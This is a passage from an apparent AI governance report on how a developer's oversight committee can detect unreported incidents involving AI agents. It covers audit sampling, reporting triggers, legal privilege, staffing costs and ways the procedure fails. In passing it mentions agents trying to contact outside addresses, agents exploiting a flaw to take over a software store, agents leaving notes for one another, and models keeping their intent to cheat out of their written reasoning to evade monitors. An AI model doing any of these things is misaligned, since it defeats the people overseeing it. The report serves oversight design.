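The procedure should also set conditions for ending a halt. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the three agencies recommend that developers check, before restarting, that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Developers should also document the remaining risk, and the committee should read that document before the tests resume. If the committee has no formal power to stop internal work, it can ask the chief executive for a halt and record the answer in its minutes.

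### When the results conflict

The company now knows of 64 reportable incidents, and the committee heard of 40 of them. That is 63% if there are no others, and less if there are. An executive could point out that 90% of the planted incidents arrived and that a random sample of 299 closed alerts contained no omissions, but neither result changes the fact that 24 incidents were omitted.

The clean sample is also unsurprising. Nine of the omissions were in tickets, which the sample did not cover. Even if all the other 15 were among the 11,400 closed alerts, a random sample of 299 would contain none of them about two-thirds of the time. The planted incidents show that on-call staff handle clear alerts well, so the committee should look for the problem elsewhere, starting with the test managers.

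Managers will dispute some of the findings. If they persuaded the committee that six of the 24 incidents were not reportable, the committee would still have heard of only 69%. It should ask for this kind of calculation whenever people disagree about individual cases, because such disagreements often make little difference to the decision.

Suppose the outside reviewer rereads the 30 downgraded tickets and thinks that 11 of them should have gone to the committee, two more than the auditors found. In both of the extra cases, an agent tried to reach an outside address and a firewall blocked it. She and the auditors agree on the facts but disagree about whether a blocked attempt counts. The committee can settle this by reading its trigger, which includes attempts, so she is right. If the trigger were ambiguous, the committee should count both cases as reportable and rewrite the trigger for the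 next quarter. When people disagree about the facts, someone has to go back to the logs.

When the committee has to act before anyone can settle a dispute, it should consider how much harm a mistake would do. A look-back review takes a few weeks of work, so one credible finding is enough to start it. A long halt is much more disruptive, but the committee can ask for a two-day pause while someone checks the finding. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts follows the same principle.

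### Trade-offs in the design

If the triggers are too broad, the important notices get lost among the trivial ones. Reading all 12,000 alerts would take 2,000 hours, or nearly four full-time analysts, and most would be false alarms. To save its members' time, the committee can send them only confirmed incidents while the analyst reads more widely. If one trigger produces hundreds of useless notices, the committee can narrow it, but the analyst should keep sampling the alerts that no longer qualify.

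If an engineer loses her bonus because she reported her own mistake, her colleagues will probably report fewer of theirs. GovAI recommends that governments try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. A company could similarly promise not to discipline staff for honest errors they report themselves. It should still punish people who alter logs or knowingly sign a false return. Managers may worry that an incident they missed will look like a lie, so the return needs a place to record doubts.

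Lawyers may want to control the investigation. In the United States, legal privilege generally lets a company keep its confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, though it does not usually protect the underlying facts. National Law Review points out that the guidance from the three agencies does not mention privilege, and it advises companies to put incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That could make the lawyer one more person who decides what the committee hears. The company can reduce this risk by keeping legal advice in a separate file from the incident register, which should contain only facts and go to the committee automatically. Sharing the legal advice with an outside trust or reviewer might weaken the privilege, so the committee should take its own legal advice on that.

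Some incident records contain details that an attacker could use. The members can understand that an agent took over a software store through an unfixed flaw without seeing working attack code. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access, in which only some people see the most sensitive material. The analyst and one technically trained member could read the full record in a secure room and tell the others whether the summary is fair.

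The procedure would take roughly 1,500 hours of work a quarter, or about three full-time employees. This assumes 520 hours for the analyst, 310 for internal audit, 480 for the second search, 100 for planted incidents and 120 for the outside reviewer. The estimate excludes storage, software and the time of engineers who answer questions. A large developer can easily afford this. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of governance to cost less than audits of models and to produce conclusions that stay valid for longer.

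A developer with 40 employees would need something simpler. It could use the same six triggers and send automatic notices to one outside director, who would also receive a monthly list or nil return from the head of engineering. An outside firm could do the audit twice a year, since the company is unlikely to have its own auditors. If monitors raised only 300 alerts a quarter, the firm could read all of them in 50 hours instead of sampling. It could also plant a few incidents, but there would probably be too few real ones to estimate how many everyone had missed. An outside lawyer should receive anonymous complaints, since the director could easily guess who had sent them.

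### What defeats the procedure

Collusion can defeat the procedure if the right people take part. Staff cannot take back an automatic notice once it has left the company, so anyone who wants to hide an incident has to prevent the alert. An engineer who controlled the monitors, the logs and the list of runs could do this alone. The company should give those jobs to different teams, so that hiding an incident would require several people, any of whom could tell the committee. Separating the jobs offers little protection if senior executives and the chief auditor are both involved. The outside reviewer might still catch them, but only if she gets her records directly from the company's systems.

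Events that leave no record are harder still to detect. An unlogged run still uses computer chips, so the analyst can look for it by comparing the chip hours on the data centre's bills with those in the list of runs. But an agent can also misbehave in a run that the company logged properly. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. If the model's actions also look ordinary, and it harms nobody who might complain, every check in the table could miss the misbehaviour.

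The checks also cover only the kinds of behaviour that the committee anticipated. If no trigger describes a new kind of behaviour, staff have no duty to report it, and auditors who apply the same triggers will not count it as an omission. In April 2026, few people would have thought to write a rule about agents leaving notes for one another in a software store. The committee can ask staff to report anything that surprises them, even if it matches no trigger, but this works only if they notice that something is strange.
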